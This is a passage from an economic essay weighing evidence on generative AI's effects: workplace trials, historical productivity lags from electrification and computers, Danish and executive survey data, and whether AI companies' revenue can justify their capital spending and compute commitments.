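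Trials are usually too short to show whether people will keep using a tool. Noy and Zhang's participants did their tasks in a single session. The Taobao trial of the agent ended after 17 days, and Alibaba gave the agent to everyone the next day. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a four-week trial of an AI assistant with 5,940 workers earlier in 2024, after which Alibaba also gave the assistant to everyone. Once every worker has the tool, researchers have no control group for measuring what happens as workers get used to it, learn better ways to use it or lose skills they no longer practise.

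Most trials also leave out costs. A 15% gain may easily be worth the price of an assistant, but agents can use much more computing power. Franzen reports that on one programming test, Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 a task at one setting and $44.70 at its highest, and that the highest setting scored lower than a cheaper one. Employers also have to pay for training and for checking the work. Today's prices may be subsidized, so a tool worth buying now may not be worth buying later.

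### Whether a positive trial predicts lasting use

Few earlier technologies went through trials like these in their first years, so nobody can estimate the likelihood ratio for a positive result. Millions of people took up the internet without a randomized trial first, so the lack of a trial is not much of a warning by itself. The blockchain companies' refusal to share any results with Burg and colleagues seems a worse sign, because a company with good results usually has reasons to publish them.

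A technology with a positive trial is probably more likely to last, because the trial shows a benefit that does not depend on fashion or resale. Several trials in ordinary workplaces are more convincing than one in a laboratory. But a useful technology can still lose to a cheaper or better one, or attract too little demand, like the "ghosts" on Gartner's charts.

A negative trial may be weaker evidence of hype than it seems, particularly when the technology is improving fast. Many office workers in 1995 might have done their jobs faster without the internet. METR's first trial found that AI slowed developers down, yet within a year METR was struggling to find developers who would work without it.

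Their reluctance complicates the trial, but it is also evidence about retention. Developers turned down paid work on their own projects because they would have had to give up AI for half of it, which is stronger evidence than a large number of free accounts. It does not prove that AI was making them faster, since the developers in the first trial had been wrong about their own speed. People may also keep a tool because it makes work more pleasant, and Balepur and colleagues' students preferred the agent even though they understood less of what they had made.

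The case for lasting use of generative AI is strongest where trials are positive and retention is good. Customer support and programming have some of the best trial evidence, although the results for experienced programmers are still unclear. The trials are much weaker evidence about whether investors will profit, because customers who can easily switch between AI companies may keep most of the savings.

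## Productivity in firms and national statistics

A tool that makes workers faster in a trial should eventually raise the output of the firms that use it, and perhaps of whole economies. The usual measure is labour productivity, which is output divided by hours worked. Economists also calculate total factor productivity (TFP), which compares output with labour and capital combined, so it does not rise just because workers have more machines.

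Even a very useful tool can be hard to find in these figures, partly for reasons of simple arithmetic. A common way to estimate a tool's effect on the economy is:

gain in national productivity ≈ share of the economy's costs in the affected tasks × average saving on those tasks

If a tool saves 15% on tasks that account for 5% of costs, the gain is 0.75%, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year over ten years. Yotzov and colleagues report that the economist Daron Acemoglu forecasts a gain of about this size from AI, at most 0.66% over ten years. Such forecasts depend heavily on the inputs. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* reports that two other economists, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, used the same formula and reached a very different forecast.

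Many economists give a second reason, which is that firms need years to learn how to use a major new technology well.

### Electric motors in factories

The economist Paul David made the best-known case for patience in his 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer*. The light bulb dates from 1879, but at the turn of the century only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in factories, according to *The dynamo, the computer and ChatGPT*. David pointed out that 1900 was about as long after the light bulb as 1990 was after the microprocessor.

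Before electrification, a central steam engine or waterwheel typically drove all of a factory's machines through shafts and belts. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, describe how manufacturers at first often just added motors to this equipment. In the "group drive" system, each motor turned a section of shaft that ran several machines, so much of the old layout remained.

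The larger gains came with "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. Manufacturers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter, single-storey buildings, and alter one department without stopping the whole plant. But few owners wanted to scrap a factory that still worked. Electricity also did not become much cheaper until after 1914–17, when large regional power stations were replacing factories' own generators. Investment conditions were good in the 1920s, and many firms built new plants designed for electricity. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929.

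American manufacturing's total factor productivity grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1% a year. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. Electricity was only part of the cause. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier, which gave manufacturers a strong reason to use labour more efficiently.

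David's account relies mostly on figures for whole industries. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, tested it with records of 714 cotton mills in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. Mills that electrified raised output per worker by about 10% relative to mills that did not. Damron compared each mill with itself over time, so the result does not simply reflect better-run mills electrifying first. The advantage was much larger for mills that ran entirely on electricity than for those that kept some steam or water power.

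Damron's findings suggest that productivity gains were visible in individual electrified mills, and that national figures lagged partly because many factories had not switched or had only partly switched. Damron also found that factories were more likely to electrify if they were within 30 km of a hydroelectric plant or belonged to a corporation, which could probably raise money more easily.

### Computers and the J-curve

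In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the New York Times Book Review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American productivity growth had slowed sharply in the 1970s and had not recovered, even though businesses were buying more computers. Growth rose to roughly 3% a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s, then faded, as Frey (2026) recounts in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*.

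Solow's puzzle arose partly because computers were still a small part of the economy. David and Wright cite estimates that computers provided no more than 1.5% of the services of American business equipment in 1979 and about 14% by 1990.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, offer another explanation, based on how statisticians count investment. It applies to general-purpose technologies, which are used across most industries, keep improving and prompt further inventions. To benefit from one, a firm has to train people, redesign its processes and perhaps develop new products. This work is an investment because its benefits come later, but national accounts measure it poorly.

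An invented example shows the effect. A firm with 100 workers produces $10 million of goods a year.

1. In the first year, ten workers stop making goods and redesign the firm's processes around a new technology. Output falls to $9 million, so measured productivity falls by 10%. But the new processes are worth $1 million to the firm, so the true value of what it produced is still $10 million.
2. A few years later, the redesign is finished and all 100 workers are making goods again. Output is $11.5 million.
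3. Measured productivity has now risen by 28% from its low point, but the true increase is 15%.

Official figures understate productivity growth at first and overstate it later. On a chart, measured productivity dips and then climbs, in a shape somewhat like the letter J.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that US total factor productivity was 15.9% above the official figure at the end of 2017, after adjusting for hidden investment connected with computers and software. In the 2018 version of the paper, the gap was 11.3% at the end of 2004. The growing gap implies that official figures still understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year, more than three decades after the personal computer arrived.

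The theory is hard to refute because the dip can apparently last a very long time. The estimates also depend partly on how highly the stock market values firms that invest in technology. During a price bubble, investors' excitement could therefore inflate the estimates of hidden investment.

### Computer users and pencil users

An alternative to using national statistics is to compare people who use a technology with people who don't. Alan Krueger's *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure* (1993) found that Americans who used a computer at work earned more than otherwise similar people who did not. If pay reflects productivity, this suggests that computers made workers more productive.

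DiNardo and Pischke (1997), in *The returns to computer use revisited*, repeated the comparison with three large German surveys and found a similar wage advantage for computer users. Workers who used calculators, telephones, pens or pencils also earned considerably more, as did those who worked sitting down. It is more likely that people in well-paid jobs tend to sit at desks and write, and were the first to get computers, than that pencils raise productivity.

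DiNardo and Pischke showed that Krueger's method could not distinguish a useful tool from one that happened to be common in good jobs, but they did not show that computers were useless. *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited* used a later wave of the same data and found that the pencil effect had disappeared, which reopened the possibility that computers had a real effect on wages.

The same problem affects comparisons of firms that use AI with firms that don't. Yotzov and colleagues found that larger, more productive and better-paying firms were more likely to use AI, so AI users would look more productive even if AI had no effect. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that large American companies with deeper AI adoption did not consistently have higher revenue per employee between 2016 and 2025. AI may not have raised productivity yet, or, outside the technology sector, firms with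 less productive staff may find AI more attractive, which would bias the comparison in the opposite direction.

### Danish pay records

A better method is to compare changes instead of levels:

estimated effect = change among adopters − change among similar non-adopters

This removes any advantage adopters already had, provided the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) applies the same method to chatbots in Denmark. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven occupations where chatbots should be especially helpful, including software development, accounting and journalism. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release.

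Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had no measurable effect on pay or hours, and their confidence intervals exclude average effects larger than 2%. They found no effect even among people who used chatbots every day or said they had become much more productive. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not hire or dismiss people at different rates from those that didn't.

Work was changing, however. Where employers encouraged use and provided a chatbot and training, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. Most users said they spent the saved time on other tasks. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation. The earnings of users who changed occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but too few users switched to affect the average.

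These results are good evidence that chatbots had not transformed Danish pay by the end of 2024. They are much weaker evidence about productivity, because the firms' financial records stopped in 2022, so Humlum and Vestergaard could not measure output after ChatGPT appeared. A firm may produce more without paying its workers more. In the mills Damron studied, the lowest-paid workers got no raise from electrification, although output per worker rose by 10%. The Danish data also predate the AI agents of 2025 and 2026.

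Workers may also keep the benefit for themselves. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed a representative sample of Korean workers and found that generative AI reduced working time by 3.8%. But workers who saved more time did not produce noticeably more. They mostly spent the saved time on leisure during the working day. This conflicts with what Danish workers said, and because both studies rely on self-reported time use, it is hard to know which is closer to the truth. If the Korean result is right, employees have a good reason to keep using AI, even though their employers would struggle to see the benefit in the company's accounts.

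### What executives report

Yotzov and colleagues asked executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia how AI had affected sales per employee at their firms. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 89% said it had made no difference over the previous three years. The average gain across all firms was 0.29%. The executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years, and those in the US expected 2.3%.

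The averages are approximate because executives chose from broad categories. Yotzov and colleagues counted any gain below 5% as 2.5% and any larger gain as 7.5%, so a few firms with very large gains would hardly affect the result. The executives have a good record of forecasting their own sales and employment a year ahead, but forecasting three years ahead for a new technology is much harder.

A survey of 734 American finance executives found somewhat larger effects. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) estimated productivity gains by asking by what percentage AI had changed each firm's revenue and number of employees, then subtracting the second figure from the first. This gave a gain of 0.6% in 2025 and an expected 1.8% in 2026. When they asked directly how much AI had raised output per worker, the answers were consistently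 higher.

Baslandze and colleagues think the difference probably reflects a delay before better work raises revenue. They note that the gains executives perceived in 2025 were close to the revenue-based gains they expected in 2026. This is weak evidence at best, because the 2026 figures were forecasts. Executives may have overestimated the benefit, as programmers did in METR's first trial, where AI slowed them down. The actual revenue figures for 2026 should help settle this.

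Public statements by companies are weak evidence of productivity gains. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that executives increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, although AI's effects on productivity are not clear in aggregate data.

### The claim that 95% of projects fail

*The GenAI Divide*, published in July 2025 by Project NANDA, a group at the MIT Media Lab, claimed that 95% of organizations were getting no return from generative AI. That figure is much gloomier than the ones above and has been quoted more often. The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly announced projects, interviewed people at 52 organizations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences.

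The 95% is the share of organizations that had not put a custom-built or specialized AI tool into use with a marked and lasting benefit. About 60% had considered such a tool, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had achieved that benefit. The 95% includes organizations that never tried such a tool, so it is not the share of projects that failed. Of the organizations that ran a pilot, one in four succeeded. In the same report, about 40% of organizations had successfully introduced general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which the 95% does not cover.

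The evidence for success or failure was also thin. The researchers relied on interviews instead of company accounts, so a project could count as having no return because nobody had measured one. People who attend industry conferences are not a random sample of managers. The group was also developing technology for networks of AI agents, and the report recommended similar systems as the remedy.

*The GenAI Divide* may still have been right that most companies had little to show for their spending by mid-2025. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said much the same a few months later. There is decent evidence that most companies had not yet seen a measurable effect, but not that 95% of projects fail, which is a much stronger claim.

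### Research at Anthropic

AI companies are a natural place to look for early gains because their staff know the tools well and much of their work is programming. METR used Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of this speedup probably came from AI helping with the research.

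This estimate is far larger than any from the surveys, but it measures something different. Models can improve twice as fast without each researcher producing twice as much or the company earning twice as much per employee. Outsiders also cannot check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors move faster.

The case suggests that large gains are possible in at least one firm that uses AI intensively. It is weak evidence about hospitals or insurance companies, where AI has to fit around older systems, regulation and customers. Even very large gains at a handful of AI developers would barely raise national productivity.

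### American productivity since 2019

American productivity has grown faster in recent years than it did in the 2010s. Most of the figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December, and cover businesses outside farming. The figure for the computer boom comes from Frey.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, annual rate |
|---|---|
| 1947 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
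| Late 1990s and early 2000s | About 3% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone | 4.9% |

The last figure is an annualized rate, which shows how much output per hour would grow if the quarter's pace continued for a year. During the quarter itself, output per hour rose by about 1.2%. The Bureau had first estimated the annualized rate at 3.6%, so the revision was larger than most estimates of what AI could add in a year. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, cautions that quarterly figures are volatile. The increase over a full year is a better guide, and it is only slightly above the long-run average.

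The timing also makes it hard to credit AI with most of the faster growth since 2019, because that period includes three years before ChatGPT existed. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, concludes that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far and that the recent pickup probably has older causes. *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (International Business Times, 2026) describes Federal Reserve research that attributes much of the improvement to more investment and heavier use of equipment and labour.

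Jason Furman, a former chief economic adviser to President Obama, told the Chinese business news outlet Yicai in July 2026 that AI had perhaps added 0.5 percentage points to productivity in total since 2019. Relative to its 2019 level, productivity is now about 6 percentage points higher than it would be if it had kept growing at its 2007–2019 rate, so Furman's estimate would explain less than a tenth of the improvement. In the same article, Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, saw no "AI miracle". By his calculations, which predate the strong third quarter, total factor productivity (TFP) did not drive the growth of 2024 and 2025 and had fallen in 2026.

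Frey is also sceptical. He cites a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that adjusts for how hard people and machines are working. By that measure, productivity grew only 0.2% over the year to the end of 2025.

Adjusting productivity figures for how intensively firms use their staff and equipment matters especially during an investment boom. When technology companies build data centres, their spending creates demand throughout the economy, and busy firms often get more output from the staff and equipment they already have. Measured productivity can then rise whether or not anyone finds a good use for the data centres. So a strong or weak productivity figure in 2026 is not very good evidence of whether AI is useful.

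### Testing the argument from delay

Some commentators now use the history of electricity to explain why AI's effects are hard to see. In *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, Messer (2026) argues that the AI boom will not show up in productivity data until companies stop cutting costs and start building. He may be right, but even if the figures stay flat for another decade, supporters of this view could still say that companies have not started building yet.

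Supporters of a failing technology could also argue that it is too early for its effects to appear in national statistics. Electricity and computers had little visible effect on early productivity statistics, but the same was true of NFTs and the Segway. The likelihood ratio for weak national statistics in a technology's first few years is therefore probably close to 1, so they should hardly change a forecast in either direction. In 1999, David and Wright thought history could show that it was too early to be disappointed with computers, but not that a surge in productivity had to follow.

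National productivity figures respond too slowly to new technologies to serve as early evidence. Productivity growth surged in the 1920s, about 40 years after the light bulb, and again in the late 1990s, about 25 years after the microprocessor. On the computer's timetable, the absence of a surge from generative AI would not count against it until the late 2040s.

Data from individual firms should resolve the question much sooner. If the delay argument is right, firms that adopted AI early and reorganized their work around it should become more productive than similar firms that did not, as the fully electrified mills did. Their advantage should also grow as the hidden investment yields results. It would be strong evidence against the argument if, by about 2030, early and intensive adopters still produced no more per hour than comparable firms, in studies precise enough to detect a gain of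 2% or 3%. The evidence would be stronger still if those firms had also finished retraining staff and redesigning their processes, because no hidden investment would remain to explain the poor results.

A long delay before productivity gains would be harder to explain for generative AI than it was for electricity, because firms can use AI without a new building or a nearby power station. Baslandze and colleagues found that the median small firm planned to spend only $12,500 on AI in 2026, and small firms spend most of their AI budgets on subscriptions, services and training. Any large hidden investment at these firms would have to be mainly staff time. But changing who does what can be slow even when the software is cheap, and a firm that has only bought subscriptions may not have started making those changes.

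The existing evidence does not settle whether AI raises firms' productivity. The Danish study has the right design, but it measures pay instead of output and ends in 2024. The S&P 500 study measures revenue per employee but cannot separate the effect of AI from existing differences between firms that adopt it and firms that don't. METR's estimate is encouraging but covers only one very unusual company.

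Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their survey twice a year. The executives they surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% by around the end of 2028. If executives then report a gain close to that, it will give the delay argument modest support. If they again report a gain of about 0.3% and again expect a much larger one over the following three years, AI will look more like hype.

People might keep using generative AI even if it failed these tests. Many use it outside work, where it cannot raise their employer's output, and the Korean workers had reason to value it even when they produced no more. But firms are unlikely to keep paying high prices for a tool that mainly gives their staff more free time, so disappointing productivity would hurt investors more than users.

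## Revenue compared with investment

Revenue is easier to measure than the customer gains that productivity studies try to measure, but it is harder to interpret because people pay for different reasons. Railway passengers pay to reach another town, so they still have a reason to buy tickets after the excitement ends. People who buy NFTs during a boom often hope to sell them for more the next month, and they lose that reason to buy when the boom is over.

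Investors also want to know whether revenue will ever cover capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as track, cables, chips and data centres. In several past booms, capital expenditure exceeded revenue by so much that investors lost heavily, although the public kept using the assets.

### Who paid in earlier booms

In the mid-1840s, British investors, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters, invested heavily in new railways. Construction spending peaked in 1847 at around 7% of national income. Britain had about 2,400 miles of railway at the end of 1845 and about 6,000 miles five years later. Many people wanted to travel by train, and passengers made about 30 million journeys in 1845 and nearly 70 million in 1850.

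Revenue roughly doubled too, to about £13 million in 1850, but by then the railways had raised some £240 million of capital. If half the revenue was left after running costs, investors were earning less than 3% a year, whereas the best lines had paid 10% before the boom.

Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies technology booms, argues in *Collective Hallucinations and Inefficient Markets* (2010) that railway investors in the 1840s had reliable figures for existing railways, which showed that demand would be too low to provide the profits they expected. His *This Time Is Different* (2010) describes an earlier railway boom, in the 1830s, that was also wildly speculative, but whose investors earned good returns. So investors don't always lose money when spending runs far ahead of revenue, and the earlier success may have made people less cautious in the 1840s.

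American telecoms companies overbuilt in the late 1990s partly because they believed a false statistic. In about five years they invested more than $500 billion, much of it borrowed, in cables, switches and wireless networks. A popular justification was that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, a claim that the telecoms company WorldCom did much to spread. Kerry Coffman and Odlyzko checked it in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998) and found that traffic was only doubling about once a year. Traffic had grown at roughly the claimed rate in 1995 and 1996, and people kept repeating the figure after growth had slowed.

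Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows nearly 2,000-fold in three years, while traffic that doubles every year grows eightfold. A company that planned for the faster rate would have expected about 250 times as much traffic as it got. Most of the new fibre-optic cable was still unused in 2002, when WorldCom went bankrupt. Internet traffic nevertheless kept growing through the crash.

The toy shop eToys also had real customers, with sales of about $151 million in the financial year to March 2000. But it lost about $189 million that year, so investors were paying for much of what customers received. The company had prepared for far more orders than it got, and its sales in the 2000 holiday season were little more than half its forecast.

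NFT marketplaces earned their money from trading fees. OpenSea kept 2.5% of each sale. In January 2022, its users traded about $5 billion of NFTs, which brought in roughly $125 million in fees. OpenSea did not have to build physical infrastructure such as railways or cable networks to earn this. Its rival LooksRare rewarded traders with its own tokens, which gave people a reason to trade with themselves. Trading across the market fell 97% by September, so any marketplace that charged a fixed percentage would have lost about the same share of its fees.

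| Boom | Who paid | What they wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | Passengers and freight customers | Transport | Poor returns for investors; traffic kept growing |
| Telecoms, 1990s | Phone and internet customers, and other network operators | Communication | Bankruptcies; later owners used the cables |
| eToys, 1999–2001 | Shoppers | Toys, partly at investors' expense | The company closed; online shopping grew |
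| NFT marketplaces, 2021–22 | Traders | Mostly a profit on resale | Fees collapsed and most traders left |

At its peak, OpenSea had much more revenue relative to investment than the railways did, so a forecaster who looked only at that ratio would have ranked NFTs above trains. The ratio is useful for judging investors' returns, but the reason customers pay is a better guide to whether people will keep using a technology. Revenue from resales depends on rising prices, so it can disappear within months.

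### How much revenue an investment needs

A simple formula gives the revenue that an investment needs to break even. It treats the investment as a loan that the owner must repay in equal yearly amounts before the assets wear out:

yearly capital charge = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

K is the amount invested, r is the yearly return that investors require, and n is the number of years the assets last. For $100 invested for two years at 10%, the charge is $57.62 a year. In the first year, $10 of this is the investors' return and $47.62 repays part of the investment, which leaves $52.38 to repay. In the second year, $5.24 is return and $52.38 repays the rest.

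Revenue also has to cover electricity, staff and other running costs:

required revenue = yearly capital charge ÷ share of revenue left after running costs

Suppose companies invest $700 billion, investors require a 10% return, and half of revenue is left after running costs. If the assets last five years, the annual capital charge is $185 billion, so the companies need $369 billion a year in revenue. If the assets last ten years, the charge falls to $114 billion and the required revenue to $228 billion. The table shows how the required revenue changes under other assumptions.

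| Required return | Life of assets | Share left after running costs | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 50% | $369 billion |
| 10% | 10 years | 50% | $228 billion |
| 5% | 5 years | 50% | $323 billion |
| 10% | 5 years | 30% | $616 billion |
| 10% | 50 years | 50% | $141 billion |

An asset that lasts 50 years is more like a railway than a computer chip. Railway investors could wait decades for traffic to grow, but the owner of a chip that lasts five years has to earn the money back within that time.

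These figures cover a single year's investment. If companies invest $700 billion every year, by the fifth year they will have five years' worth of assets to pay for and will need about $1.8 trillion in annual revenue.

The formula also shows why people can keep using a technology after its investors have lost their money. In the five-year example, running costs are about $185 billion a year. If customers will pay only $200 billion a year, investors recover little, but the owners are still better off running the equipment than switching it off. A new owner who buys the equipment cheaply can make a profit. Global Crossing, which owned a worldwide cable network, went bankrupt in 2002 owing about $12 billion, and a Singaporean company bought a majority of the business for $250 million.

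### What AI companies spend and earn

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. For the whole year, Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. The total is $720–740 billion, slightly more than the $700 billion in the example.

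Some of that money pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and buildings last longer than chips. The example therefore gives only a rough idea of the AI revenue these companies need, and it leaves out other builders. *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase* (Peck, 2026) reports an estimate that AI infrastructure will cost $10.3 trillion through 2032, or 3.6% of GDP a year. That is a larger share than America spent on average during its railway, highway, electricity or telecoms booms, but well below the British railway peak of 1847.

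Revenue from AI is hard to identify at companies like Google and Meta, because better AI may help them sell more advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI, so their accounts are easier to interpret. The figures below come from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026), and *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026).

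| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Third-quarter revenue compared with a year earlier | About 12 times as much | Almost 3 times as much |
| Adjusted operating result, third quarter | $2.5 billion profit | $10.9 billion loss |

Anthropic's adjusted result excludes charitable contributions and the shares it gives employees as pay. With those costs included, it made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. OpenAI may make different adjustments, but the gap between the two companies is far too wide for that to be the main explanation.

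Bernstein and Cummings (2026) argue in *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* that AI companies' losses are much larger than those of Amazon and Uber, which supporters of AI companies often cite as businesses that also lost money for years. In 2025 Anthropic lost $1.76 for each dollar of revenue and OpenAI lost $1.60. These rates were more than double Uber's in 2016 and more than five times Amazon's in 1999. They were also higher than eToys' loss of about $1.25 per dollar in its last full financial year.

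The comparison was already out of date for Anthropic when the third-quarter figures appeared, because its operating loss had fallen to about 3 cents per dollar of revenue. OpenAI's adjusted loss was still $1.09 per dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the second quarter, but its total loss had grown because its revenue had grown. Heavy losses in one year are evidently a poor guide to the next when revenue is growing this fast.

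Anthropic's spending commitments are a larger concern. By the end of September, it had agreed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure. This is about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. According to Deutscher, Google and the chip designer Broadcom account for nearly a third of the total, and Amazon, Oracle and SpaceX each have deals worth more than $100 billion.

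The money is not all due at once. If Anthropic had to pay it in equal amounts over ten years, for example, it would owe about $90 billion a year, compared with current revenue of about $68 billion a year. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover about a sixth of the commitments. In its November share offering, it planned to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, according to *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That would bring in $56–63 billion before fees. Most of the rest will have to come from customers or more investors.

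Anthropic has a sensible reason to commit so far ahead. Its operating loss came mainly from computing power bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. Long contracts will make its services cheaper to run if demand keeps growing, but will be very expensive if it doesn't.

### Bernstein and Cummings's calculation

The Stanford economists Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings make the most detailed case that AI revenue is too low. In *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time* (2026), they apply a more elaborate version of the break-even formula to six companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX.

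1. They estimated that the six companies had spent about $1.2 trillion on AI since 2024 and earned $277 billion of revenue from it.
2. They took the spending as given and calculated the future revenue that would justify it, counting money that arrives later as worth less than money that arrives now.
3. They did this for two targets. The lower one just covers what the companies pay to raise money from lenders and shareholders. The higher one matches the return on their existing businesses.
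4. They assumed that the money must come in quickly, because technology companies expect AI chips to earn revenue for only five or six years.

Bernstein and Cummings found that the six companies need $2.4–3.8 trillion of revenue over the next six years to justify what they have already spent. In the next year alone they would need $520–850 billion, about three to four and a half times as much as this year. Adding forecast spending brings the total for 2026–2030 to $5.7 trillion, which would require $13.1–18.7 trillion of revenue over ten years. The lower end is about as much as the companies earned from all their businesses in the past ten years.

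The simple formula gives results within Bernstein and Cummings's ranges. With a 10% return, a five-year life and half of revenue left after running costs, each dollar invested needs about $2.64 of revenue over its life. The $1.2 trillion already spent would need about $3.2 trillion, and the planned $5.7 trillion about $15 trillion. This is some reassurance about their arithmetic, but the 50% share was chosen only for illustration, and a different share would change the results.

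Other analysts have reached similar results. Callum Williams of The Economist compared several estimates, and Bernstein and Cummings report that all of them put the added AI revenue needed by 2030 at $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion a year. The agreement is less convincing because the analysts presumably all started from much the same spending forecasts.

The gap of nearly $1 trillion between spending and revenue so far is the weakest part of the calculation. Much of the equipment is new and has years of use ahead of it, so it would not be expected to have paid for itself already. On the other hand, the $277 billion is revenue before subtracting electricity and other running costs.

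Peck makes the requirement even more extreme, writing that the companies would have to triple or quadruple their AI revenue every year for a decade. Tripling it every year for ten years would multiply it by 59,049. Bernstein and Cummings required growth of that kind only in the next year.

### Whether revenue can catch up

The best reply to Bernstein and Cummings is that AI revenue has been growing faster than their calculation requires. Their estimates imply that the six companies earned about $180 billion from AI this year. To reach $2.4–3.0 trillion in 2030, revenue would have to roughly double every year for four years, to 13–17 times that amount. OpenAI's quarterly revenue has almost tripled in a year, and Anthropic's has grown twelvefold. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) describes strong demand at the big cloud companies too.

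The task looks easier still if current revenue is higher. In their October article, Bernstein and Cummings say revenue must reach only five or six times its current level, under the "most general possible assumptions". That implies current revenue of about $500 billion and growth of 50–57% a year. The difference between $180 billion and $500 billion affects the result more than most of the technical choices in the model, and it depends on which companies and sales count as AI.

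Recent growth rates may not last. Anthropic's revenue rose 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Growing 47% a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year, but growth usually slows as companies get bigger, and each doubling requires twice as many new dollars as the last. Doubling from $1.5 trillion to $3 trillion in one year would require adding as much annual revenue in that year as in all previous years combined.

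Also, most of the $5.7 trillion has not been spent. If revenue is lower than expected, companies can build less and would then need less revenue. The $13.1–18.7 trillion is therefore a test of whether their plans make sense rather than a debt. But firms that have signed long contracts have less room to change course, and Anthropic alone has signed for $895 billion.

The assets might also last longer than Bernstein and Cummings assume. With the formula's other assumptions unchanged, a ten-year life would reduce the yearly revenue needed for the $5.7 trillion from about $3.0 trillion to $1.9 trillion. Buildings and power connections should last at least that long. Older chips may keep working too, but their owners will struggle to charge much for them if newer chips can do the same work with less electricity.

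*The AI Capex Cycle* (2026), by the wealth manager Bessemer Trust, makes a broader case for optimism, arguing that AI spending, unlike many past investment booms, is supported by strong demand, large customer commitments and generally healthy company finances. The point about finances is convincing for companies such as Google and Microsoft, which can pay for many mistakes out of their other profits. The commitments are less reassuring because some of the largest come from AI companies that still depend on investors' money.

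The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest. According to Peck, Goldman Sachs also found that the big cloud companies' AI revenue is below what they need to break even, but the bank is more hopeful about eventual returns. Cummings expects AI to produce trillions of dollars of profit, but too late to justify the current spending. Late revenue would be fine for the technology and for companies that invest later, but it would not help those who bought chips in 2026, because the chips would be worn out or obsolete by then.

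Bernstein and Cummings have shown that investors need several more years of exceptional growth, but not that such growth won't happen. Their case for a bubble would be stronger if AI revenue were growing at an ordinary rate.

### Circular financing

Some of the revenue that AI suppliers report comes from customers they have financed themselves. An invented example shows how this works.

1. A cloud company pays $10 billion for shares in an AI developer.
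2. The developer agrees to spend $10 billion on the cloud company's computing services.
3. As the developer uses the services, the cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue.

The cloud company has received its $10 billion back as sales, but no outside customer has paid anything yet. If the developer uses the computing power to build a product that earns $20 billion, the investment was a good one. If the product earns only $2 billion, the sales will stop and the shares will lose most of their value.

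Circular financing differs from NFT wash trading because the supplier delivers a real service, and the developer's own customers may be outsiders who pay for something useful. It more closely resembles lending during the telecoms boom, when equipment makers such as Lucent lent money to new telecoms companies, which used it to buy the lenders' equipment. When the borrowers went bankrupt, the equipment makers lost their loans and their customers.

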